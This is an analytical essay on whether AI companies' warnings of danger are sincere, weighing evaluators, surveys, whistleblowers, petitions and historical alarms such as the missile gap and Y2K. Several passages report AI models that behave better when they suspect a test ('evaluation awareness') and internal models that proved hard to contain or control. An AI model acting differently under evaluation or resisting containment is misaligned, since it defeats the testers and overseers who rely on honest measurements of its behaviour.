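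METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an error in its methods would affect what outsiders believe about both. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. These ties could make METR too gentle with a company or too ready to accept its fears. People who think AI is harmless seldom choose a career in testing it for danger, so the whole profession may lean towards seeing danger.

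A model that suspects a test can mislead every tester at once, and Apollo lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons for watching models in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of runs when it thinks nobody is testing it and in 1 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test nine times in ten, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 percent of runs, and a second laboratory will get about the same wrong figure. This error makes models look safer than they are, so it casts more doubt on a clean result than on an alarming one. A model might also hide an ability, but it can't fake one, so if Mythos reached the end of AISI's network, it had the ability to do so.

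The best protection against testers merely repeating each other's results is to use varied testers. AISI used simulated networks, Mozilla used its own code, and Stenberg had good reason to complain about a bad report. They depended on the same company for the model but shared little else. If the chance that one of two such testers in effect repeats the other is one in ten instead of one in two, the ratio for the pair is about 12. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A different team can repeat a published test with its own staff and money, but no one can check an employee's confidential remark that way.

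### Corroboration by opinion

Forecasts of catastrophe have no test like AISI's, so people who defend the warnings turn to expert opinion. Scott Alexander cited a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more.

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part. Suppose 35 percent of researchers see a 10 percent risk, and a fifth of that group replies but only a tenth of the rest do. Out of 1,000 researchers, 70 worried ones and 65 others would reply, so 52 percent of respondents would be worried. A majority of respondents could therefore be worried even if only about a third of the field is. The survey could also understate concern if the most frightened people have left AI research.

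In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance of disaster ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on how the question described the disaster. Building AI systems also does not make someone good at forecasting, as researchers showed when they guessed 2054 for a Millennium Prize solution.

The 1,580 respondents' answers are not independent confirmations either, because many respondents have read the same arguments, some of them from the developers, and none can run an experiment on extinction. However widespread the worry is, the survey provides almost no evidence about specific claims, such as what Mythos can do or whether a swarm could take over the internet within a year.

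### From the claim to the motive

Corroboration is direct evidence about whether a danger claim is true, but only indirect evidence about the developer's motive. Suppose 80 percent of sincere developers' warnings are true, but only 50 percent of strategic developers' warnings are, because strategic developers warn whenever it benefits them. The same tester as before, which confirms 80 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones, would confirm 68 percent of sincere developers' warnings and 50 percent of strategic developers' warnings, a likelihood ratio of only 1.36 in favor of sincerity. After a confirmation, an observer who had thought the two motives equally likely would be 58 percent confident that the developer was sincere. The same confirmation would raise that observer's belief in the danger from 65 to 88 percent.

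A strategic developer may even prefer true alarms. Customers who buy a model because of its frightening reputation will notice if it can't do much, so a company that wants to profit from fear does best by warning of dangers that testers will confirm.

The developer's decision to invite testers is better evidence of its motive, provided it didn't know what they would find. A company that had inflated its claims would be unwise to let a government laboratory run independent tests and publish the scores. Anthropic let AISI do this, but it had already tested Mythos and could expect the results to support its claims, so it risked little. Giving METR free access to its offices was riskier, because Anthropic couldn't know which of its records would look bad.

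If Anthropic routinely exaggerated danger, outsiders who read its risk reports should find them too alarming. METR has found the opposite. It thought Anthropic's February case for very low risk was badly supported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic has a reason to be calm in these reports that doesn't apply to an essay by its chief executive, because crossing a threshold creates duties for the company. So the reports are evidence against a general habit of exaggeration, but the company may still save its stronger language for audiences who can't hold it to any commitment.

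## What do departures, staff letters and leaked messages reveal?

A company writes its risk reports and its chief executive's essays for an audience, but employees sometimes show what they think in less prepared ways. Revealed belief is what a person's private acts or personal sacrifices suggest they believe, as opposed to what they say in public. For example, an employee might give up money in order to speak, or write in a diary, which people seldom expect the public to read. Old records can also help if the speaker had nothing to sell at the time.

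Most of this evidence is about employees, but critics mostly accuse leaders. A researcher's honest fear is evidence about the chief executive's honesty only if the researcher has heard the chief executive talk, or if both have probably drawn the same conclusion from the same facts.

### What two researchers gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI policy researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million. He now thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

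Kokotajlo would have lost his shares for speaking, not for leaving. Someone who quits out of boredom or for a better job can sign the promise and keep the shares. If a worried leaver refuses to sign 5 percent of the time and an unworried one 0.5 percent of the time, a refusal raises the odds that the leaver is worried tenfold. Some unworried leavers might refuse because of a grudge against their boss.

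In the end Kokotajlo lost nothing. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause. But Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. He also gained public recognition and started a non-profit that warns about AI.

The clause is also mild evidence against the idea that stories of deadly AI helped sell OpenAI's products, since the company would then have had little reason to threaten the people most likely to tell them. The evidence is mild because the clause covered all criticism, and lawyers put such terms in many contracts.

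Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with seven posts on X, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

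Anyone who quits gives up shares they haven't yet earned, whatever their reason. If Coxon's shares were worth $4 million and he earned them evenly over four years, he could have kept $500,000 of them by waiting until November to quit and publish the same posts. He would have lost the other $3.5 million either way, so speaking in September would have cost him only $500,000. An activist might have accepted that loss, with the midterm elections and two share sales approaching. Coxon would then have been acting strategically, but for political influence rather than profit.

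Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. If alarm raises AI companies' valuations, as some critics say, he could profit from his own warning. But he called OpenAI irresponsible, and he wrote that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models, which would hurt any company whose value depends on its next model.

Sources disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. In a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months. Coxon had been training models for three years, so a short stay limits what he knows about Anthropic's executives more than what he knows about the technology.

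Coxon also gained an enormous audience, with 169 million views of his first post within five days. Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had about 6 million, and those of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), a critic of the movement to prevent AI catastrophe, described what appeared to be a coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. paddo answered that anyone who leaves with a message arranges coverage. Such planning shows that Coxon wanted people to hear him, which is consistent with his believing what he wrote.

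Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. His complaint may have been accurate, but he left one well-paid job for another, so his departure is weaker evidence of belief than Kokotajlo's. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Outsiders can check in a year or two whether he did.

### How the companies answered

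Anthropic first responded by telling CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. In a CNN interview on 13 September, which paddo quotes, Amodei agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. But in an essay released the day before, Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He accepted Coxon's description of the danger but rejected the remedy that would have hurt Anthropic most, so his agreement is little evidence that he was sincere.

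Altman welcomed the essay on the day it came out. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. If true, this is stronger evidence than his endorsement, because it concerns private conversations that took place before the public ones. Minutes or messages from August could confirm it.

Coxon was not persuaded by either man. In November he told an audience at Stanford that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees", according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). He thought staff would otherwise leave in large numbers. A developer may therefore promise caution to keep its engineers, as well as for the motives critics usually list, such as impressing customers or lawmakers.

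But the accusation makes sense only if the engineers' fear is real, because companies don't need to appease staff who aren't worried. So Coxon is accusing the companies of believing in the danger but not meaning what they say about the remedy. Three weeks later Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, which was more than lip service. Coxon had left by then and could not have known about the plan from the inside.

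### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within a day of Coxon's resignation, two researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

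Hubinger risked little by giving a 10 percent estimate, because Amodei had already given a range of 10 to 25 percent. Admitting the lack of a plan was riskier, because Hubinger is one of the people responsible for finding one, and his employer markets itself as the careful company and was about to publish a prospectus. A researcher who wanted to advertise Anthropic could have described the danger without admitting the lack of a solution. His post is therefore good evidence that he was honest, but only indirect evidence about Amodei.

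*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon had similarly written that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If both are right, the companies' leaders have been understating their fear in public, which is the opposite of strategic alarm.

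Neither man named anyone, so outsiders have to take their word for it. VandeHei and Allen reported that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly spooked over several months, which supports the two men's claims. An anonymous survey asking staff for their rank and risk estimate would be a better check, and the METR evaluators now working inside Anthropic could run one.

Current employees usually own shares, which give most of them more reason to keep quiet about danger than to raise the alarm. Suppose a researcher has $5 million in shares, including $3 million not yet earned. If an alarming post raised the company's value by 0.01 percent, the researcher would gain $500, but a one in a thousand chance of being fired over the post would cost $3,000 on average. Most employees are therefore unlikely to be raising alarms to increase the share price, as a sceptic may suspect.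 That motive is more plausible for a founder with $10 billion in shares, who would gain $1 million from the same rise and is much harder to fire.

A researcher who quits an AI developer for a non-profit gives up a salary but can still have an indirect interest in the developers' share prices, if the non-profit's funder depends on them. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, depends on two share listings for its next $40 billion a year.

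### A petition that the bosses signed

In July 2026, the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI developers backed the statement, which was published a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The signers wanted the option of a pause but did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The signers included Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, of OpenAI. An employee risks little by signing what the boss has signed, and might feel pressure to do so.

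The personal comments reveal more than the signatures. The statement's website carried 76 of them, so about one signer in fifteen wrote one. Two OpenAI employees used language that the company's lawyers probably would not have chosen. Leo Gao called the situation a "deadly race" and wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop on its own. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the pace of development.

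*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a student newspaper investigation (Wang, 2026), alleges that effective altruists used the statement, the break-in and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, has long funded work on AI risk. Wang notes that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the statement, and he traces their leaders and donors to the movement. He also found that Guidelight's Steven Adler had donated to a political fund financed largely by a group whose main donor is Anthropic.

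These ties show that the statement was organised, which the signers did not hide, since it credited both groups. They are poor evidence that Anthropic was in charge. Three months later, Nathan Calvin of Encode was among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill. Organising can also explain how the signatures were collected, but not why a thousand employees of competing companies agreed with the text.

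### Those who said nothing

Many more employees did not sign the letters, and most people who leave an AI company say nothing publicly. Their silence counts as evidence only if they could have spoken without losing much.

If 300 people leave a company and three warn the public, the estimate of how many were worried depends on how often worried leavers speak out. If 20 percent do, three speakers suggest that about 15 of the 300, or 5 percent, were worried. If only 2 percent do because the company can take back $2 million, the estimate rises to about 150, or half. OpenAI's exit terms therefore meant that its former staff's silence before May 2024 offered almost no reassurance.

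In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies held important information about risks and had only weak obligations to share it. Eleven of the signers, including Kokotajlo, were current or former OpenAI staff. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly cover illegal acts and much of what worried the signers was legal. They asked the companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered risk, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, allow open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

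The letter described no particular danger. One signer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. The letter is better evidence of how risky it was to speak, because all four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist openly signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Speaking about the danger had become much less risky, so each of the 1,200 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence of conviction than each of the letter's 13, though there are far more of them.

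On 24 November 2026, Axios again relied on anonymous staff for *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

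Anonymous staff gain no fame, which rules out one of Coxon's possible motives. But readers can't tell how many people "many" refers to, or whether they work on the models or in accounts. The report also contains both bad and good news for investors. The company, whose shares had just started trading, can't sell its best model, but that model is far more powerful than anything on the market. A strategic leaker would have stressed the model's power and left out the failure to contain it.

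### Private messages and who picked them

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its purpose as a non-profit. The case made years of private messages public.

In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman therefore did not invent this race argument to excuse a product. However, Musk was rich and had publicly compared AI to summoning a demon, and Altman wanted his support, so even this private message may have been a sales pitch.

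In a January 2016 message that OpenAI later published, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was replying to a worry that open research would help somebody unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Sutskever did not expect the public to read the message, and he apparently both believed in the danger and planned OpenAI's public image around hiring. Such mixed motives make companies like OpenAI hard to judge.

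In a 2017 diary entry that the court made public in January 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Altman describes another episode from 2017, which Alexander quotes. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had given executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

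The diary is stronger evidence than Hedley's account, because Brockman wrote it at the time and for himself, whereas Hedley was recalling a conversation from nine years earlier. Hedley is also not neutral, since he now leads Guidelight, one of the groups behind the July petition. But the two accounts agree, and together they weaken any claim that caution was Brockman's first priority in 2017. They don't show that he thought AI was safe, because he could have expected it to be dangerous and still wanted to be a billionaire.

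Readers of a lawsuit see only the messages the lawyers picked. Suppose a company's leaders have written 10,000 messages. If they are sincere, perhaps one in a thousand sounds cynical, because of a bad day or a clumsy joke, for a total of ten. If they are strategic, perhaps one in a hundred does, for a total of a hundred. A lawyer who wants ten damaging exhibits can find them in either company, so the exhibits alone have a likelihood ratio of about 1. A random sample of all the messages, drawn by an outsider, would be better evidence. In Musk's case, it helped a little that OpenAI also chose messages, and chose them to embarrass him.

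### Before there was a company to protect

On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the danger of superintelligent AI. The institute put the 62-page transcript on its website a few months later, so it did not catch anyone off guard, but it is valuable because of its early date.

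Amodei's records from 2017 are more relevant to what he asks for now. While working at OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped the growing number of organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety. He had hired Hedley, whose presentation proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Amodei's 2026 plan similarly moves from coordination among companies to a global agreement.

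David Sacks thinks this coordination would be a cartel. Limits on a race help whoever is ahead, but Amodei wanted cooperation both when he was ahead and in 2017, when he worked for a small laboratory well behind Google. That would be odd if he had designed the plan to protect Anthropic's lead. If a sincere advocate would have left such a record with probability 0.5, and someone who thought of the plan for its present advantage with probability 0.1, the ratio is 5, which raises a 50 percent belief in sincerity to 83 percent. This update applies only to the general idea of coordination. The details, such as limiting how fast capabilities advance instead of how high they go, are recent and suit Anthropic.

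Alexander collected these records to show that the suspicion of a corporate plot is wrong, so his selection deserves the same skepticism as a litigant's choice of evidence. Amodei's case deserves less skepticism, because choosing which records to include cannot create a 2013 transcript.

### Hired for being worried

Agreement among Anthropic's staff may be better evidence about its hiring than about its models. Every candidate has a "culture interview". *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that one applicant had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

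If 30 percent of qualified applicants think AI could be catastrophic, and a company's interview passes 80 percent of them but only 30 percent of the rest, the company hires 24 worried people for every 21 unworried ones. More than half of its new staff would then be worried before they had seen any company secrets. The interview may filter less strongly in practice, since some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching and can learn what to say.

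The interview is modest evidence that the leaders are sincere. A company that only pretended to be afraid would have little use for engineers who might hold it to its word and cause trouble, as Coxon did. But it could still benefit from hiring staff who care about the mission, because they are harder for rivals to lure away with money.

Comparing companies helps to show whether staff worry about AI because of their experience at work or because their employer hired people who were already worried. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and several senior people at Google signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and neither company is known for choosing recruits by their fear of AI. Calculating the share of each company's research staff who signed would show how much the worry depends on the employer.

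### What they saw and what they fear

An insider's testimony is worth more than an outsider's when it concerns something that only an insider could observe.

| Who | What they saw or heard | What they fear |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | The terms for people who left, and how the company behaved | About an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone |
| Coxon, Anthropic and OpenAI | Executives voicing fear in private, and models that noticed they were being tested | Human extinction by the end of the decade |
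| Hubinger, Anthropic | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | More than a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade |
| Anonymous staff, November 2026 | Internal models that were hard to contain in tests | Harm if the companies release them |

The middle column contains facts that evaluators with access could confirm. The last column contains forecasts, and whether they are right is a separate question from whether the forecasters are honest. Coxon distinguished facts from forecasts when Mills asked him, saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He could have invented an incident, and admitting that he had seen none weakens his case against Anthropic, which makes the rest of his account more believable.

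Insiders have one advantage as forecasters. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* points out that they work with models weeks before the public sees them, and with early results from future models months ahead. This helps them judge how fast capabilities are growing, but it helps much less with judging the risk of extinction, which no internal test measures. The same article describes an Anthropic employee who spends nights and weekends discussing these questions with equally preoccupied people, and discussion in such a group can lead to errors as easily as to insights.

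An outsider can ask insiders what they saw that turned their worry into alarm. If several people at different companies describe the same kind of observation, such as a model escaping an unpublished test, METR's staff can look for it in the records. If they mostly cite public essays, working at the companies has added little to their forecasts.

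## How do the tests perform on earlier technical alarms?

Nobody can yet check how well the tests work on AI companies, because most of the companies' private records are closed and many of their forecasts are unresolved. Older alarms about technology are easier to check, since historians have read the letters and in most cases we know whether the danger arrived. For each of the five alarms below, the earliest from 1888, the questions are who raised it, what they stood to gain, what they lost by raising it, whether they behaved consistently, who confirmed it and whether the danger was real.

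### Edison's side against alternating current

In 1888 Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, and their rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again near the customer. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, and because the power lost as heat grows with the square of the current, the same wire loses a hundredth as much. Westinghouse could therefore use thinner copper wire and reach customers further away. In December 1888 he claimed to have taken orders for 48,000 lights in one month, compared with the 44,000 that the Edison company had reported for a year.

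That June Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, had written to a New York newspaper attacking alternating current as a public danger. Hughes (1958), in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*, traced what he did next. Brown experimented with help from Edison's laboratory and killed a dog with alternating current before an invited audience at Columbia College. New York had just adopted electricity for executions, so Brown arranged for the state to use Westinghouse generators and advertised the alternating current they produced as the "executioner's current".

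Brown said he only wanted to save lives. In August 1889 the New York Sun printed 45 letters from his files, including correspondence with Edison and the Edison company. In one he assured Edison that his scheme would shut off the overhead alternating-current circuits in the state. Brown offered $500 for help in convicting whoever had opened his desk, more or less admitting that the letters were genuine. Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry* reports that Edison was secretly paying him.

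The campaign cost the Edison side little more than advertising would have. Brown challenged Westinghouse to a public duel in which each man would take shocks from the current he favoured, but he could expect Westinghouse to refuse. The Edison side was also inconsistent. Brown held patents for running indoor lamps on high-voltage circuits, and Edison had opposed capital punishment before he recommended his rival's current for it, according to *What Was the War of the Currents*.

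By 1890 Brown was claiming that alternating current had killed thirty people. Westinghouse's agents investigated the deaths and found only one that the current might have caused, though they were no more neutral than Brown.

Still, the hazard was partly real. According to American Heritage, alternating current is more likely to kill than direct current at any given voltage if people handle it carelessly. In October 1889 a crowd watched a lineman named John Feeks die in the wires above a Manhattan street, and four days later the city's chief health inspector recommended banning high voltage from the wires. Franklin Pope, an engineer who had argued for alternating current, died of an accidental shock from it in 1895. Brown's error was to treat the danger as a reason to outlaw the system, when insulation, better transformers and buried cables could make it safe enough for every home.

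Elihu Thomson, an inventor at a third company, Thomson-Houston, advised against selling alternating current until he had a protective device for the transformer. The company began selling alternating current in 1887. This looks like sincere precaution, because Thomson held back his own product over a specific fault and only until he had fixed it. Two years later, Thomson-Houston was quietly helping Brown against Westinghouse while selling alternating current itself. The same company can evidently take a sincere precaution and support a strategic alarm about the same danger.

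### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American officials and politicians warned that the Soviets would soon have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A secret forecast that December allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election.

The people who warned most strongly about Soviet missiles stood to gain from the alarm. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Senator Stuart Symington, who pressed the issue in Congress, was a former secretary of the Air Force. He got many of his figures from a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates.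 In June 1961 Air Force intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at about 120, while Army and Navy intelligence thought there were only a few.

The Air Force's conduct suggests that it believed its missile gap figures. It gave high figures in secret estimates as well as in public, but this is weak evidence because the people who set its budget also read the secret estimates. The stronger evidence is that by 1960 it kept about a third of its bombers on alert, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. This exhausted the crews and would have been pointless if their commanders had not feared a surprise attack. On the other hand, after the gap disappeared, the Air Force went on asking for more missiles than the Kennedy administration would buy.

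The forecasters erred partly in their method. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the supposed gap came from comparing the missiles the United States had planned with estimates of the future Soviet force. The warners used a capability claim, the number of missiles a country could build, as a forecast of what it would do. The agency calls its own estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". A draft paper in the CIA's declassified file *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

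Photographs from the Corona spy satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, settled the matter. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The public did not see the first Corona photographs until February 1995 (CIA, 1995), so for 34 years anyone without a security clearance had to take the government's word for this. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report create the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

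### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, by contrast, spent more than a decade playing down a real danger before it supported limits. It was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer.

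*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's response. In 1975 the company pledged to stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also helped pay for academic research, lobbied for a delay of two to three years, and warned that the industry supported 200,000 American jobs. DuPont later explained that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual, leaving time to study the question first. In the early 1980s new estimates of the eventual loss fell to between 2 and 4 percent, the political pressure eased, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

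A sincere company could have doubted the theory in 1975, as many scientists did, but it is harder to explain why such a company would drop the research that would let it keep its pledge.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone losses, and that September the company endorsed international limits. It supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to halve production. According to the campaigners' history *Du Pont*, the company was still resisting effective controls when its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators on 4 March 1988 that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment. Eleven days later an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

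The announcement was less of a sacrifice than it looked, because CFCs had become a poor business with too many factories and flat prices. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few rivals could make them. With invented figures, suppose it sold 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne and made $50 profit on each, or $5,000 in total. If it then sold 50 tonnes of a substitute at $7,000 a tonne and made $1,400 on each, its profit would be $70,000. Customers would never have paid that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed a government to take CFCs off the market. It also preferred the treaty to an American law that would have moved faster but not applied to European producers.

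Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Falkner (2005) similarly argues that firms help write environmental rules because they control the technology the rules depend on. DuPont's gain resembles the one Philip Morris sought from the tobacco law, though DuPont had a replacement to sell. DuPont did not get everything it wanted, since Congress taxed the windfall profits and later limited some of the substitutes too.

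An admission against the seller's interests is normally believable, but by 1986 DuPont's interests had changed. Judging an admission therefore requires knowing what the company had available to sell at the time.

The danger was real throughout. Aircraft measurements in 1987 tied chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole, and the treaty has since halted 99 percent of world production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Anyone who dismissed the warning in 1988 because DuPont would profit from it would have been wrong about the ozone layer, even though DuPont did stand to profit.

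### The year 2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people were predicting power cuts, bank failures and worse.

Some people who warned early about the millennium bug had little to sell. Peter de Jager, a former programmer, spent eight years on the subject and paid $400,000 a year to run a website without sponsors. He had said that flying would be safe, so he planned to spend midnight on 31 December 1999 in an aeroplane (The Irish Times, *Defying the bug at 32,000 feet*). The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well in 1996, partly in case the bug caused unrest. In *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), he admits that the well has since broken and that he may not bother to fix it. Buying the house and neglecting the well are both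 good evidence of what he believed at the time.

A repair industry grew up around the Y2K warnings. Thomas (2017), who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, says in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers had to buy replacements. He also concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent. Quiggin (2005), an economist who had been a sceptic in 1999, thinks in *The Y2K scare* that the industry amplified a fear that already existed.

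Stephen Horn, the congressman who led the House inquiry, took customers' spending as proof that the danger was real. He argued in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that boards of directors would never have let listed companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars. Quiggin's explanation for the spending is that managers could lose their jobs or face lawsuits if they did nothing and a system failed, while nobody would blame them for spending too much. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and prevents a 1 percent chance of a $100 million breakdown. It saves an expected $1 million, so it isn't worth the money. If the breakdown would also bring $1.5 billion in damages, the expected saving is $16 million, and a sensible board pays. The board then spends real money, but more because it fears a jury award than because it fears the bug.

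Managers' private statements could differ from what they told their superiors. The manager of a large British repair project told Umpleby, a management scholar, that he thought the effects would be small. He kept this from top managers because he needed them to stay worried enough to support the work.

Almost nothing serious happened on 1 January 2000, and both those who had warned about the millennium bug and those who had doubted the danger took this as proof that they were right. BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* quotes the sceptic Anthony Finkelstein, a professor of software engineering, comparing the repairers to a man who sells tiger repellent in a London suburb and points out that no customer has been eaten. But some of the faults were real. Thomas lists several that engineers caught in time, including one that would have stopped British anti-aircraft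 missiles from firing, and others they missed, including one in a hospital computer system that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

Countries that did less repair work help show whether Y2K passed quietly because of the repairs or because the danger was small. In September 1999 a US Senate committee named China, Russia and Italy among the places where it feared breakdowns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February, yet little went wrong there either. If Italy had, say, a 20 percent chance of a quiet January 2000 if the danger was large and a 95 percent chance if it was small, an observer who began evenly split between the two should end up 83 percent confident that it was small.

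Thomas replies that late starters got patches and tools that others had paid for. Italy did spend about $97 per telephone line in 1999, half the American figure. If that help raises Italy's chance of a quiet January to 50 percent even when the danger is large, the observer's confidence falls to 66 percent.

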